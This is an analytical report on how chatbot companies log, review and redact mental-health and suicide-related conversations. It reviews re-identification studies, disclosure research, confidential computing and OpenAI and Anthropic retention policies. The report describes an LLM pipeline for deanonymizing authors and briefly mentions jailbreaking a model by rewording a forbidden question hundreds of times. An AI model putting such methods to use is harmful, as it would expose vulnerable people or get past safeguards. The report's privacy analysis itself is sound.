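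Other companies make the choice clearer. Anthropic told reporters that people review only the chats of users who have turned the setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats.

Removing names may not settle OpenAI's legal position in Europe either. Constantin cites a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company's duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the company itself knows. If OpenAI can link a conversation to an account, it would have to tell the user about the contractors even if no contractor could identify the user.

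### What 240 invented conversations gave away

Whether a contractor or thief could identify who wrote a conversation depends on what remains after the name is removed. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, published in October 2026, measures how much a language model can infer about someone from one conversation.

The researchers drew 240 profiles from the National Health Interview Survey, a nationally representative American survey, with 80 from each of three levels of psychological distress. Claude played each person in a chat with a GPT model that could not see the profile. The researchers instructed Claude to treat personal details as private, write briefly and deflect questions that felt too sensitive. A GPT model then read each transcript and tried to infer 21 attributes, such as age, occupation, marital status, diagnoses and whether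 the person was in counselling. It could give up to three ranked guesses for each.

On average the model found enough evidence to guess nine of the 21 attributes:

| Measure | First guess correct | Any of three guesses correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all attributes it guessed | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy on mental health attributes | 74.6% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy on demographic and social attributes | 80.4% | 92.3% |
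| Share of the full profile recovered | 33% | 41% |

The last row is lower because every attribute the model did not guess counts as unrecovered there. A third of a profile is about seven attributes.

The first-guess figures are more meaningful than the three-guess figures because the survey's distress scale has only three levels, so a model with three guesses is almost bound to include the right one. The study's most striking result has a similar weakness. The researchers counted any of three guesses when they found that 239 of the 240 conversations exposed at least one of six sensitive mental health attributes and 108 exposed all six. But the model's first guess about the person's mental health conditions was right in about 222 of the 240 conversations, so the main finding holds even when only first guesses count.

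Some of those guesses may have been easy, since anyone who reads a conversation about feeling low might guess depression or anxiety. The researchers did not report how often a model would have been right if it had known only that the person was seeking support, so the results don't show how much reading each conversation improved the guesses.

Short conversations offered little protection. The number of messages a person wrote explained only about 4% of the variation in how many attributes the model could guess. However, every conversation had at least six messages from the user, so the study doesn't cover someone who types one sentence in distress and leaves. It also doesn't cover people who come back every night, whose transcripts would probably reveal much more.

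To check whether the invented conversations were realistic, the researchers ran the same model on HOPE, a collection of real counselling transcripts. It found evidence for 9.11 attributes per real conversation, almost the same as the 9.03 in the invented ones. The totals hide large differences, though:

| Attribute | Invented conversations that revealed it | Real transcripts that revealed it |
|---|---|---|
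| Severity of depression | 86% | 27% |
| Mental health conditions | 98% | 58% |
| Age | 47% | 88% |
| Sex | 25% | 86% |
| Region of the country | 0.4% | 12% |

The study therefore probably overstates how much people reveal about their symptoms and understates how much they reveal about who they are. Age, sex and region help most in identifying someone, so real conversations may be easier to trace than those in the study.

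Synthetic data can't settle that. HOPE has no profiles to check the guesses against, so the accuracy figures come only from conversations generated by one model and analysed by another. The clients in HOPE were talking to human counsellors, and people may tell a chatbot different things. Their moods also changed much more from one message to the next than those of the invented users.

### From a profile to a name

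A profile can be correct without identifying the person. In the study's most revealing conversation, the model recovered 15 of the 21 attributes. Those 15 described a 43-year-old married woman with a child, a master's degree, a job treating patients in a hospital, and a history of anxiety and depression. Thousands of Americans might fit that description.

Knowing her location would quickly narrow the search. Suppose she lives in a city of 100,000 where 1.3% of people are 43 and half of those are women, which leaves 650. If one in 20 of them treats patients for a living, about 33 remain, and if a third of those have a master's degree, 11. A colleague might recognise her at once, though a stranger would still have to guess. The model almost never learned where the invented users lived, but the memory summaries in Project Lily can supply it.

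Language models can also help strangers identify who wrote an anonymous text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to match anonymous writing to a known person. A model first extracts identifying details from the text, such as jobs, places and interests. The system then searches a large set of candidates for people with similar details. Finally, a model compares the closest candidates and decides whether any of them is a match.

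The researchers tested the system on people whose identities they already knew, for example by linking accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. At its best, the system identified 68% of the people, and 90% of the names it gave were correct. Methods without language models identified almost nobody at that level of accuracy. At these rates, the system would give the wrong name for about eight of every 100 people. If the text were about suicide, each error would attribute one person's crisis to someone else.

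These results don't transfer directly to private chats. The people in the tests had written a lot in public, which gave the system something to match. Someone who has told only a chatbot about their illness may have left no public text about it, but they may also have told the chatbot their job, town and hobbies.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) tested text that is closer to a chat log. Anthropic had published interviews that Claude conducted with people about how they use AI, after removing identifying details. Using ordinary language models with web search, Li linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications, and in some cases identified the author who had given the interview. A quarter is a high share for text that a company had considered safe to release, although scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish their work.

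### What redaction software misses

OpenAI's tool for removing personal details, Privacy Filter, is a small language model that reads a text once and masks anything it recognises as belonging to one of eight categories: names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web links, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI released a public version in April 2026 and uses a specially trained version itself.

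On a standard benchmark, the public version caught 98% of personal details, and 94% of what it masked was correct. The chance of missing at least one detail grows with the number of details in a conversation. At a 2% miss rate, if a transcript contains 30 personal details and the misses are independent, there is about a 45% chance that at least one is left unmasked.

Real conversations could be harder to redact. Tonic.ai, which sells a competing redaction service, notes in *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (2026) that the benchmark consists of artificial text. In OpenAI's own test on text from a specialised field, the filter's F1 score, which combines missed details and false alarms, rose from 54% to 96% after OpenAI trained it on examples from that field. OpenAI has not published the error rate of the version it uses on ChatGPT conversations, so neither figure shows how much personal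 information reaches Project Lily's contractors.

Even a filter that made no mistakes would leave most of a person's story in place. None of the eight categories covers a diagnosis, a job or a family situation. If someone wrote, "I'm the only midwife on the island and I've stopped taking my lithium," a perfect filter would mask nothing, and anyone on the island who read the message would know who wrote it.

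*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) found that a commercial Microsoft tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical exam questions, because a reader could infer much of it from what remained. A company could also remove jobs, illnesses and relationships, but an engineer might then be unable to tell whether the chatbot's reply had been dangerous.

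OpenAI acknowledges these limits, saying that Privacy Filter "is not an anonymization tool" and that human review remains important for medical text. For a conversation about suicide, someone may therefore have to read the private details to check that the software has removed them.

### Which records are dangerous in a leak

The danger depends on what a record reveals and on how easily a stranger can connect it to a person:

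| Record | Leaked with an account name | Leaked without one |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Exposes the person's own words, and other people they mentioned | Often recognisable to someone who knows the person, and sometimes traceable by a stranger |
| Safety summary | Gives an extortionist the worst disclosure in a sentence or two | Usually too vague to trace, unless it includes an unusual detail |
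| Classifier score | Marks the person as possibly suicidal, rightly or wrongly | Reveals almost nothing |
| Count | Does not apply, because a count has no account names | Harmless unless the group is very small, a risk that differential privacy reduces |

Transcripts pose the greatest overall risk because deleting the account name does not reliably prevent someone from identifying the person. A company that keeps them for research should protect them as if the names were still there.

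Safety summaries are less revealing but easier to abuse. Vastaamo's extortionist had short notes with names attached, and stolen summaries with names would give a blackmailer much the same material. OpenAI's summaries expire after a limited time, which reduces how many a thief could take at once. But ChatGPT has to connect each summary to the right user for it to work, so OpenAI cannot simply separate the summaries from accounts.

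A score is dangerous almost entirely because it is linked to an account. A company that needs scores only to measure how well its classifier works can delete the account details and lose very little. But if it also wants to spot people whose risk is rising, it has to keep the link, and a leak would then expose a list of people whom software had marked as suicidal. Because false flags are so common, most people on that list might never have been at risk, but they might have to show someone the conversation to prove it.

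## Whether logging and review make people disclose less

Leaks and court orders hurt people who have already confided in a chatbot. Logging could also do harm by making people too afraid of what will happen to their words to confide at all, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The Supreme Court assumed it was real when it created the therapy privilege in *Jaffee v. Redmond*, but Robbins doubts that it matters much for chatbots.

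People might disclose less to a chatbot because the company stores what they write, because staff may read it, or because someone may act on it by calling the police or telling a parent. A person who doesn't mind storage may still be terrified of a police visit. The three also don't always occur together, since a company can store conversations that nobody reads, or let staff read them but never contact anyone. Studies of disclosure are therefore useful only if it is clear which of the three their participants had reason to fear.

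### What teenagers would tell a doctor

*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford et al., 1997) reports a randomised trial in which 562 pupils at three suburban Californian high schools listened to a recording of a visit to a doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one version, promised confidentiality with limits in another, and did not mention confidentiality in the third. The pupils then answered an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with this doctor.

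Among pupils who heard no promise, 39% were willing to discuss sensitive subjects (sexuality, drug use and mental health), compared with 46.5% of those who heard either promise. The gap in willingness to come back was wider, at 53% compared with 67%.

The comparison between the two promises is the most relevant to chatbots because the doctor heard the same things in both versions, and only the chance of the doctor telling someone else differed. It therefore tests the fear that the doctor will act on what a pupil says. 72% of pupils would return if promised complete confidentiality, compared with 62% if the promise had limits. Given the size of the groups, the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 19 percentage points.

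The limited promise still did better than saying nothing, by 62% to 53%, although chance could explain some of that difference. Teenagers who are told nothing may assume the worst. If so, an honest notice about when a company will alert someone could put off fewer of them than no notice would. But the notice could discourage chatbot users who wrongly believe that the law protects them as it would with a therapist, because it would take away that reassurance.

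The pupils were judging a fictional doctor, and they may act differently in distress than they said they would. A survey of high school students, *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), found a similar reluctance to confide in doctors they already had. Among students with a regular source of care, 86% would see their usual physician about a physical illness, but only 57% would go there with questions about pregnancy, AIDS or drug use that they wanted to keep private. Some of the others may have planned to go to another clinic, so the survey doesn't show how many would have asked nobody.

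### A stranger in the next room

Researchers can isolate the fear of another person's attention by telling some people that a human is watching and others that no one is. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues did this in *It's Only a Computer* (2014) with 239 adults recruited through the classified-advertising site Craigslist. Each person talked to an animated interviewer on a screen, which asked about topics like sleep and nodded or sympathised at suitable moments.

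The researchers told half the participants that software ran the interviewer. They told the others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing the interviewer's replies. Separately, the researchers varied who was actually in control, so some people who believed they were talking to software were talking to a hidden human, and vice versa.

Only the belief that a person was there affected participants' fear of being judged. Those who thought they were talking to software scored 16.5 on a scale of this fear, compared with 18.6 for those who thought a person was there. The first group also tried less hard to make a good impression, scoring 56.3 against 59.8 on another scale. One participant who had heard about the colleague complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

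The effect on fear is probably smaller than the 0.75 standard deviations Gratch and colleagues report. Their averages and test statistic imply about 0.39, close to the 0.37 they report for impression management. They also excluded more than a third of the people they recruited, including those who were wrong about who controlled the interviewer.

These scales measure how people felt, not what they disclosed. Lucas and colleagues published another paper in 2014 on what appears to be the same experiment. HealthExec's *Patients share more with virtual docs* reports that observers in that experiment rated people who believed they were talking to software as more willing to disclose. Those people also showed sadness more intensely.

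Unlike a colleague watching live, a ChatGPT reviewer sees a conversation only afterwards, if at all, and most users never receive any sign of the review. The fear should therefore be weaker for most people. But Gratch and colleagues promised both groups anonymity, whereas a chatbot company can usually link a conversation to an account, so a user who does think about reviewers has more to worry about than the volunteers did.

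### Soldiers with and without their names

Armies screen soldiers for mental illness and suspect that many hide it, so they have tested how recording soldiers' names affects what they disclose. In *Under Reporting of Suicide Ideation in US Army Population Screening* (2017), soldiers at a routine health reassessment also filled in two research questionnaires about suicide risk, one of them anonymous.

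| Where soldiers answered | Linked to the soldier | Official screening | Reported suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous questionnaire | No | No | 5.1% |
| Linked questionnaire | Yes | No | 3.0% |
| Health reassessment | Yes | Yes | 0.9% |

In the table, the reported rate is about two-fifths lower when answers are linked to individual soldiers than when they are anonymous, and a further 70% lower on the official form, where an answer could have consequences. The forms may have asked their questions differently, so neither figure measures the effect of fear alone. Still, the official screening recorded less than a fifth of the anonymous rate.

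A British study comes closer to testing the effect of storage alone. Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, gave questionnaires to 611 military personnel in Iraq. Every second questionnaire asked for a name, service number and home address. The researchers promised everyone that commanders would not see individual answers and that nobody would be referred for care, so a named form created a record but was not supposed to lead to any action.

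The result was mixed. Probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) appeared in 4.8% of the anonymous forms and 1.7% of the named ones, but these percentages represent only 15 and 5 people. For common mental disorders such as anxiety and depression, the rates were 22.9% and 18.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Fear and colleagues found the contrast puzzling and suggested that soldiers might see PTSD as a greater sign of weakness than common mental disorders.

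The two studies suggest that a named record deters some people and that the prospect of consequences deters more people. However, the studies covered different armies and different symptoms, and the British questionnaire's measures were not specifically about suicidal thoughts.

A sympathetic listener can also lead people to disclose more. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, asked 24 American soldiers back from Afghanistan about three symptoms of PTSD. The soldiers reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on an anonymous version and 0.79 to an animated interviewer, even though they knew that the researchers were recording them on video during the interview.

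The interviewer had asked more open questions than the forms, which may explain some of the difference. When Lucas and colleagues used the same wording for both with 126 soldiers and veterans, the difference was smaller (1.21 symptoms against 1.05) and could have been due to chance. People with milder symptoms still reported noticeably more to the interviewer. If a modern chatbot has a similar effect, its friendly manner might lead people to confide despite their worries about storage. Their confiding would then be poor evidence that they had accepted the risk.

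### Why therapy clients hide suicidal thoughts

Many people hide suicidal thoughts even from someone they have chosen to see for help. Life in Mind's *Non-disclosing youth* describes a survey of 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had been in therapy and had had suicidal thoughts. Of these, 39% had never told their clinician about the thoughts.

In *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts. Seventy per cent cited fear of what would happen outside therapy, above all being hospitalised against their will. These clients already accepted that a therapist would hear them and take notes, and were mostly afraid of what the therapist would do next.

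Richards and colleagues interviewed 26 patients who had reported no suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire at a health care visit, but whose records showed a suicide attempt within the next 60 days. One reason for not reporting such thoughts was fear of the consequences, according to Psychiatric News' *Study Examines Why Patients May Not Discuss Suicidal Thoughts During Doctor Visits* (2018).

Other comparisons fit this explanation but don't prove it. In *Who are the patients who deny suicidal intent?* (2022), 10.4% of patients disclosed to a research assistant and 5.6% to a clinician. Both listeners were human, but a clinician usually has more power over what happens to a patient. The research assistants may also have asked better questions or had more time.

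Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* mentions a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a phone interview less than 24 hours later. Suicidal thoughts can come and go within hours, so some of those people may have answered truthfully both times.

This evidence makes it likely that a chatbot company would deter more people by contacting the police than by storing their messages, but it doesn't show how many people either would deter. Blanchard and Farber studied only people who had concealed something, and removing the reason someone gives for staying silent wouldn't always lead them to speak.

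Blanchard (2017), in *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy*, suggests the modest remedy of telling clients clearly what would lead to hospitalisation. He argues that clients control what they reveal and want enough information to decide. OpenAI's Trusted Contact partly follows this approach by warning users before a reviewer looks at their conversation. But the company does not say whether staff otherwise read the messages of suicidal adults, so anxious users have to guess.

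### Crisis lines that send help without consent

Some crisis lines send police or an ambulance to a caller who seems about to attempt suicide, even if the caller objects. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) examined 491 reports on callers whom counsellors in an American network had judged to be at imminent risk. The counsellors got the caller to cooperate in about three-quarters of cases and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter. The share of all callers who are sent emergency services without cooperating would be much lower, since most callers are not at imminent risk.

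Trans Lifeline, a peer-support line for transgender people, promises not to contact emergency services without the caller's consent. Its supporters argue that the possibility of a police visit keeps people from calling. This is plausible, especially for people who have had bad experiences with the police, but call records can't confirm it because they leave out anyone who was too frightened to call. Comparing lines with different policies wouldn't confirm it either, since frightened people would tend to choose a line that asks for their consent.

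Even proof that the practice deters people would not be enough to condemn it. An ambulance sent against someone's wishes may save their life, so a policy could deter some callers and still prevent more deaths than it caused. Chatbot companies have to weigh the same harms and benefits with less information, because they usually can't hear the person's voice or ask a trained counsellor to keep them talking.

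### Searches after the Snowden revelations

In June 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. Researchers then looked for changes in what people read and searched for online. Their studies are the best-known evidence of a chilling effect from storage and possible reading alone, since few ordinary users had reason to expect a visit from the authorities.

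Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell abruptly after the 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance and then kept declining. Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, compared Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after the revelations. People searched less for terms that raters thought might get someone into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, they also searched less for personally sensitive terms, which is closer to hiding an illness.

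It is disputed whether surveillance caused these falls. Nobody could randomly assign people to hear the news, so anything else that changed in the same months might have caused them. For instance, interest in terrorism might have been fading by June 2013 anyway, after the Boston Marathon bombing that April. Penney also tracked less sensitive articles, which helps to rule out a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic but not a loss of interest in terrorism.

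Even if the causal claim is right, looking up car bombs in an encyclopedia differs from telling a chatbot that you want to die. A reader can easily do without the article. Someone in despair may need to talk so badly that they accept the risk of review, or may have so much to lose that they say nothing.

### What chatbot users say about privacy

In interviews, some chatbot users worry about privacy and others don't, but their habits are often the same. Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 American participants in August and September 2024. They kept the word "privacy" out of the recruitment material to avoid attracting unusually anxious people. Thirteen participants worried that employers, insurers or other outsiders might obtain their conversations. Seven assumed that HIPAA or similar rules protected them.

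Ten participants withheld or disguised details, or took technical precautions. A woman aged between 65 and 74 asked the chatbot to treat her troubles as those of a character in a book. Another participant left out names and exact dates. The other eleven took no precautions. Some trusted the company, some thought resistance was pointless, and five hoped their data might help other people.

These interviews took place a year before OpenAI explained that staff review some flagged conversations and may contact the police, so they can't show how people responded to that news.

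Some of the 18 Americans in Vecchione and colleagues' study tried to protect their privacy. Several chose Claude over ChatGPT because of what Anthropic said about data protection, and others used temporary chats or a service that needed no account. Knowing more about how companies handle data did not reliably make participants more worried or more careful, and even those who knew more could use only the settings a company offered.

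For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United Kingdom who had a mental disorder, had previously been in therapy and used chatbots for support. The interviewers asked about privacy, but participants did not discuss it in detail. A few said they left out identifying information or avoided telling their whole life story, but most talked far more about whether the chatbot would judge them.

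One man felt able to tell ChatGPT things he had deliberately withheld from his therapist. Another found it easier to raise sexual anxiety with Microsoft's Copilot than with a doctor. Both were more troubled by the reaction of someone in front of them than by a record on a company's computer. This is consistent with the experiment by Gratch and colleagues, in which people were more guarded when they believed a person was listening.

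People may also keep suicidal thoughts from a chatbot for reasons unrelated to privacy. Several of Purohit and Heuer's participants said they would want a human in a crisis, and one said she would phone her doctor if she were actively suicidal. If she did that instead of telling ChatGPT, a researcher would be wrong to count it as a chilling effect, and she might be safer.

### When people disguise what they mean

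Users who disguise details deserve as much attention as those who stay silent. A user who presents her own despair as a story keeps some privacy and still gets a reply. But software may classify her message as fiction, and the chatbot may answer a question about a character instead of offering her help. She would also be missing from any count of suicidal users.

Monitoring could therefore make distress harder to detect. If people learn that certain phrases lead to a review or a call to their parents, some will avoid those phrases and keep talking. The company would see fewer flags and might think its users were doing better. None of these interview studies measured how often this happens.

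### Why people worry and confide anyway

People can sincerely worry about privacy and still confide in a chatbot, because the help is immediate and a leak or subpoena may never happen. Seven participants in Kwesi and colleagues' study acknowledged that their data might harm them later but thought the immediate help was worth the risk. Purohit and Heuer cite a median British wait of 45 days between referral and a second contact with care, and 251 days at the 90th percentile. People facing such waits may turn to a chatbot even if they are uncomfortable doing so.

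Others have given up on privacy. One participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study reasoned that since companies would use her data anyway, she might as well benefit from it. People also disagree about what is sensitive. Kwesi and colleagues interviewed one man who worried more about his financial details than about what he told the chatbot about his mental health.

Vecchione and colleagues argue against reading continued use as trust or acceptance, because their participants had few alternatives. That is fair for people who had lost their insurance or couldn't afford a therapist, but less convincing as a general rule, since some users had thought about the risk and considered it small. Interviews can also exaggerate concern, because a researcher's question about hacking may prompt a new worry.

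### More than a million disclosures a week

OpenAI reports that more than a million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. Fear of logging therefore doesn't stop everyone from disclosing distress, which is strong evidence against the claim that people need confidentiality to talk to a chatbot at all.

But the figure counts only people who disclosed, so it can't show how many others kept quiet out of fear. If 1.35 million people disclosed in a week, OpenAI would publish that same count whether fear had silenced 150,000 others (one in ten of those who would otherwise have disclosed) or 675,000 (one in three).

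OpenAI could check whether the rate of disclosure changed after August 2025, when it described its human reviewers and police referrals. The comparison would have the same weakness as the Wikipedia study, because OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and the new model may have changed what people told the chatbot. The company has also changed how it detects distress, so a fall in the number of disclosures it counts might come from the detection software.

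People who avoid a chatbot because of its logs may have nobody else to tell. Among the American soldiers who reported suicidal thoughts on the anonymous questionnaire, 56.4% had told no one, so people like them would not necessarily turn to a friend or a doctor instead.

### Who is most likely to stay silent

Teenagers have a reason to hold back, because the adult a company alerts may be the person they are hiding from. Ford and colleagues' results suggest that this matters to some of them. The trial measured teenagers' willingness to see a doctor again but not what happened to those in danger, so it doesn't show that parental notices do more harm than good.

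People whose work depends on their health also have a lot to lose by disclosing distress. The largest effect in any of these studies is the fall in reported suicidal thoughts on the Army's official screening, and a diagnosis can affect a soldier's postings and security clearances. Pilots or police officers might react similarly, but soldiers are not a good guide to how the average ChatGPT user would react.

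Purohit and Heuer are concerned about people who may face legal punishment for what they reveal, such as an abortion or their sexuality. People who have been hospitalized against their will may also be wary, because they know what disclosure can lead to. There is little evidence about men and ethnic minorities. Blanchard notes that both were under-represented among his therapy clients, so his findings can't show whether these groups hide suicidal thoughts more often or for different reasons.

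The interview studies have a more basic gap, because they recruited people who already used chatbots for support. Purohit and Heuer call for research on people who needed help but decided against using a chatbot. A chilling effect would be most likely to have affected this group.

### An experiment that could measure the effect

A randomised trial could separate storage, reading and action. Researchers would recruit adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts, give them all the same chatbot and tell each group truthfully how it would handle their conversations:

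| Group | Storage | Staff may read | Staff may contact someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deleted after each session | No | No |
| 2 | Kept for 90 days | No | No |
| 3 | Kept for 90 days | Yes | No |
| 4 | Kept for 90 days | Yes | Yes |

Each group differs from the one above it in only one way. If disclosure fell only in group 4, for example, companies could keep and review conversations with less worry about discouraging disclosure, but they would have to think harder about whom they alert.

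The main outcome would be the share of people who told the chatbot about their suicidal thoughts. Software could count these disclosures without showing anyone the text, but it would miss any that people had disguised. Researchers should therefore survey participants anonymously afterwards, asking what they had left out or altered and whether they had told anyone else.

An ethics board might reasonably object to groups in which nobody would respond to an emergency. The researchers could show everyone crisis numbers and add a button that connects the user to a counsellor. That would reduce the danger but also make the chatbot safer and more reassuring than the ones people use at home.

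The trial would need only roughly 1,550 people, about 390 in each group. If half of group 1 disclosed, that would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%.

A company testing different notices on its ordinary users would need many more people, because so few users mention suicide in a given week. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, detecting a one-tenth fall in that rate would take about a million people per group. Four groups would need about four million people, less than half a per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, so OpenAI could run the test in a week. The results would also be more realistic than those of an outside trial, where volunteers would know from the consent form that researchers were studying what they disclosed.

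## Whether one failed conversation can be investigated without exposing the person

A chatbot can fail one user badly without any visible change in the company's statistics. Tools like Clio hide or blur small groups of conversations, so anyone who wants to know why the chatbot gave a dangerous reply has to study the conversation itself. But the user may be alive and may not want a stranger to read it.

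Investigators have five main options:

| Method | What the investigator sees | What the method loses | Whom the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access, with every viewing recorded | The whole transcript | Privacy from the reviewers | The reviewers, and whoever checks the record of viewings |
| Redacted excerpts | Selected passages without names | The build-up to the failure, and any clue the redaction removed | Whoever picks the passages, and the makers of the redaction software |
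| Synthetic reconstruction | An invented conversation with the same pattern | Proof of what the chatbot told this user | Whoever reads the original to write the new version |
| Donation by the user or family | Whatever the donor hands over | Every case in which nobody donates | The recipient |
| Automated review in confidential computing | A finding produced by software | Anything nobody programmed the software to look for | The chip maker, and the people who wrote and inspected the program |

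Restricted access preserves the most evidence. Anthropic uses it for some business customers' conversations with its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, only a small set of approved reviewers can open a conversation, their software stops them from copying or downloading it, and they cannot alter the log of who opened what. A common way to build such a log is to include a digital fingerprint of each entry in the next one, so that deleting an entry creates a detectable mismatch.

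An access log can't stop a reviewer from photographing the screen or remembering a name. It mainly helps catch people afterwards, and only if someone outside the team checks it. In 2008, UCLA Medical Center moved to fire at least 13 employees for looking at Britney Spears's records during her stay in its psychiatric unit, but it identified them only after they had read the records.

Redacted excerpts expose less about a person than the full conversation does. A hospital could redact them on its own computers, without sending the text elsewhere, using OpenAI's open-weight Privacy Filter. But redaction software misses some details and leaves most of the person's story in place. Someone also has to read the whole conversation to choose the relevant excerpts, and a company choosing passages about its own failure has a reason to pick ones that make it look better.

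In a synthetic reconstruction, engineers write a new conversation that follows the same pattern but involves a different person, then check whether the chatbot fails again. They need the model version that made the original mistake and have to run the test many times. If the model gives the bad reply 5% of the time, one run will probably show nothing wrong, while 60 runs have about a 95% chance of showing the failure at least once. Reconstruction helps engineers fix a model, but a family can't use it to prove what the chatbot wrote in the original conversation.

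Of the five methods, only donation starts with the user's choice. A person could donate a conversation after recovering, when they are better able to decide than they were in the crisis. The donated cases wouldn't be typical, though. People who feel ashamed may not donate, and relatives can't donate a conversation they don't know about. A donor also can't consent for a partner or friend whom the conversation describes.

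### How confidential computing works

Encryption can protect text in storage and crossing a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt the text to work on it. At that point an administrator with enough access can read it. Confidential computing uses special hardware to prevent this, and remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program the hardware is running.

Suppose a company wants software to check whether its chatbot missed signs of suicidal intent, and the user wants proof that the software does nothing else:

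1. The company publishes the program's code, and outside experts inspect it. They calculate the program's measurement, a long number that changes if anyone alters even one character.
2. The company loads the program into a protected area of a processor. The processor encrypts this area's memory, so the machine's operator sees only scrambled data.
3. The processor measures the program it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key built into the chip. The signed statement also contains a public key that belongs to this running copy of the program.
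4. The user's device checks the signature with the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurement with the one the experts calculated. If either check fails, the device sends nothing.
5. If both checks succeed, the device uses the program's public key to encrypt the key that unlocks the transcript. Only the program in the protected area can decrypt it.
6. The program reads the transcript, answers a fixed list of questions, releases the answers and erases the key.

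Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is harmless. A program that emailed every transcript to the company's managers would pass the same checks, so the inspection in the first step matters as much as the hardware. Inspection is harder if the program includes a language model, because no one can tell from a model's code everything its answers might contain.

Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Every update changes the measurement, so experts have to inspect the program again. A user who appeals the software's finding may need a human to read the text that the system was designed to hide from everyone.

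The hardware has weaknesses too. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems. An attacker needs physical access to the machine, which rules out most hackers but not the company that runs the data centre.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI has built Private Safety Processing, a system that lets software look for danger across many conversations while keeping the text from OpenAI's staff. The company announced it on 19 August 2026. Until then, the safety software for business customers with zero data retention judged each exchange separately, so it could miss a pattern that spread over several.

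OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two versions of zero data retention. In one, the conversations stay in storage that the customer controls. In the other, OpenAI stores them, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversation with OpenAI, for example to appeal. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for human review because US law requires it to report them.

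OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. Its developer documentation now cites one and refers customers to Appendix A for more on the version in which OpenAI stores the logs. According to the documentation, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review, and it excludes this content from human review "unless required by applicable law". That exception suggests that someone at OpenAI could read a conversation in at least some cases, which is hard to reconcile with the August statement that staff have no copy of the keys.

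OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep flagged conversations and have people read them. The customer's users might not know this has happened.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that keeping text from employees is different from keeping it from a company's systems. Software has to decrypt a conversation to scan it, wherever the conversation is stored. Published attestation could let customers verify what that software does, but OpenAI didn't offer it in its August announcement.

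### Anthropic's 30-day rule and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic first took the opposite approach. From 9 June 2026, it required business customers, including those with zero data retention, to let it or their cloud provider keep conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. It argued that some attacks can be spotted only by looking across many requests, such as when someone rewords a forbidden question hundreds of times until the model answers.

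Anthropic later changed how it described the safeguards. In June it wrote that staff could open a conversation only if software had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A later version, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, gives a flag only as an example of when staff can review a conversation. It also exempts any conversation flagged by the safety software from automatic deletion, while the June version exempted only those in a safety investigation. Both versions promise approved reviewers and a tamper-proof log, but the later one omits the block on copying. Anthropic may not have changed what its reviewers do, but it promised customers less.

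Many companies disliked the rule. In August Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was planning an alternative, and Anthropic confirmed the plan, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The system stores conversations in the customer's own cloud account, where Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of them and sends flags to the customer's staff to investigate. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers in regulated industries wanted this because their staff already had clearance to read such material.

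The system was in public beta by late November. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and replies on their own servers. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that each flag produces a "Safety Case" containing neither the prompts nor the replies. A customer who wants to know what happened has to consult the stored conversation.

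| System | Who controls the stored text | What the AI company's staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| Private Safety Processing, customer's storage | The customer | Category and severity of an alert |
| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's storage | OpenAI stores it; the customer controls the keys, according to the August announcement | The same, plus content if the law requires human review |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers |
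| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | No prompts or replies |

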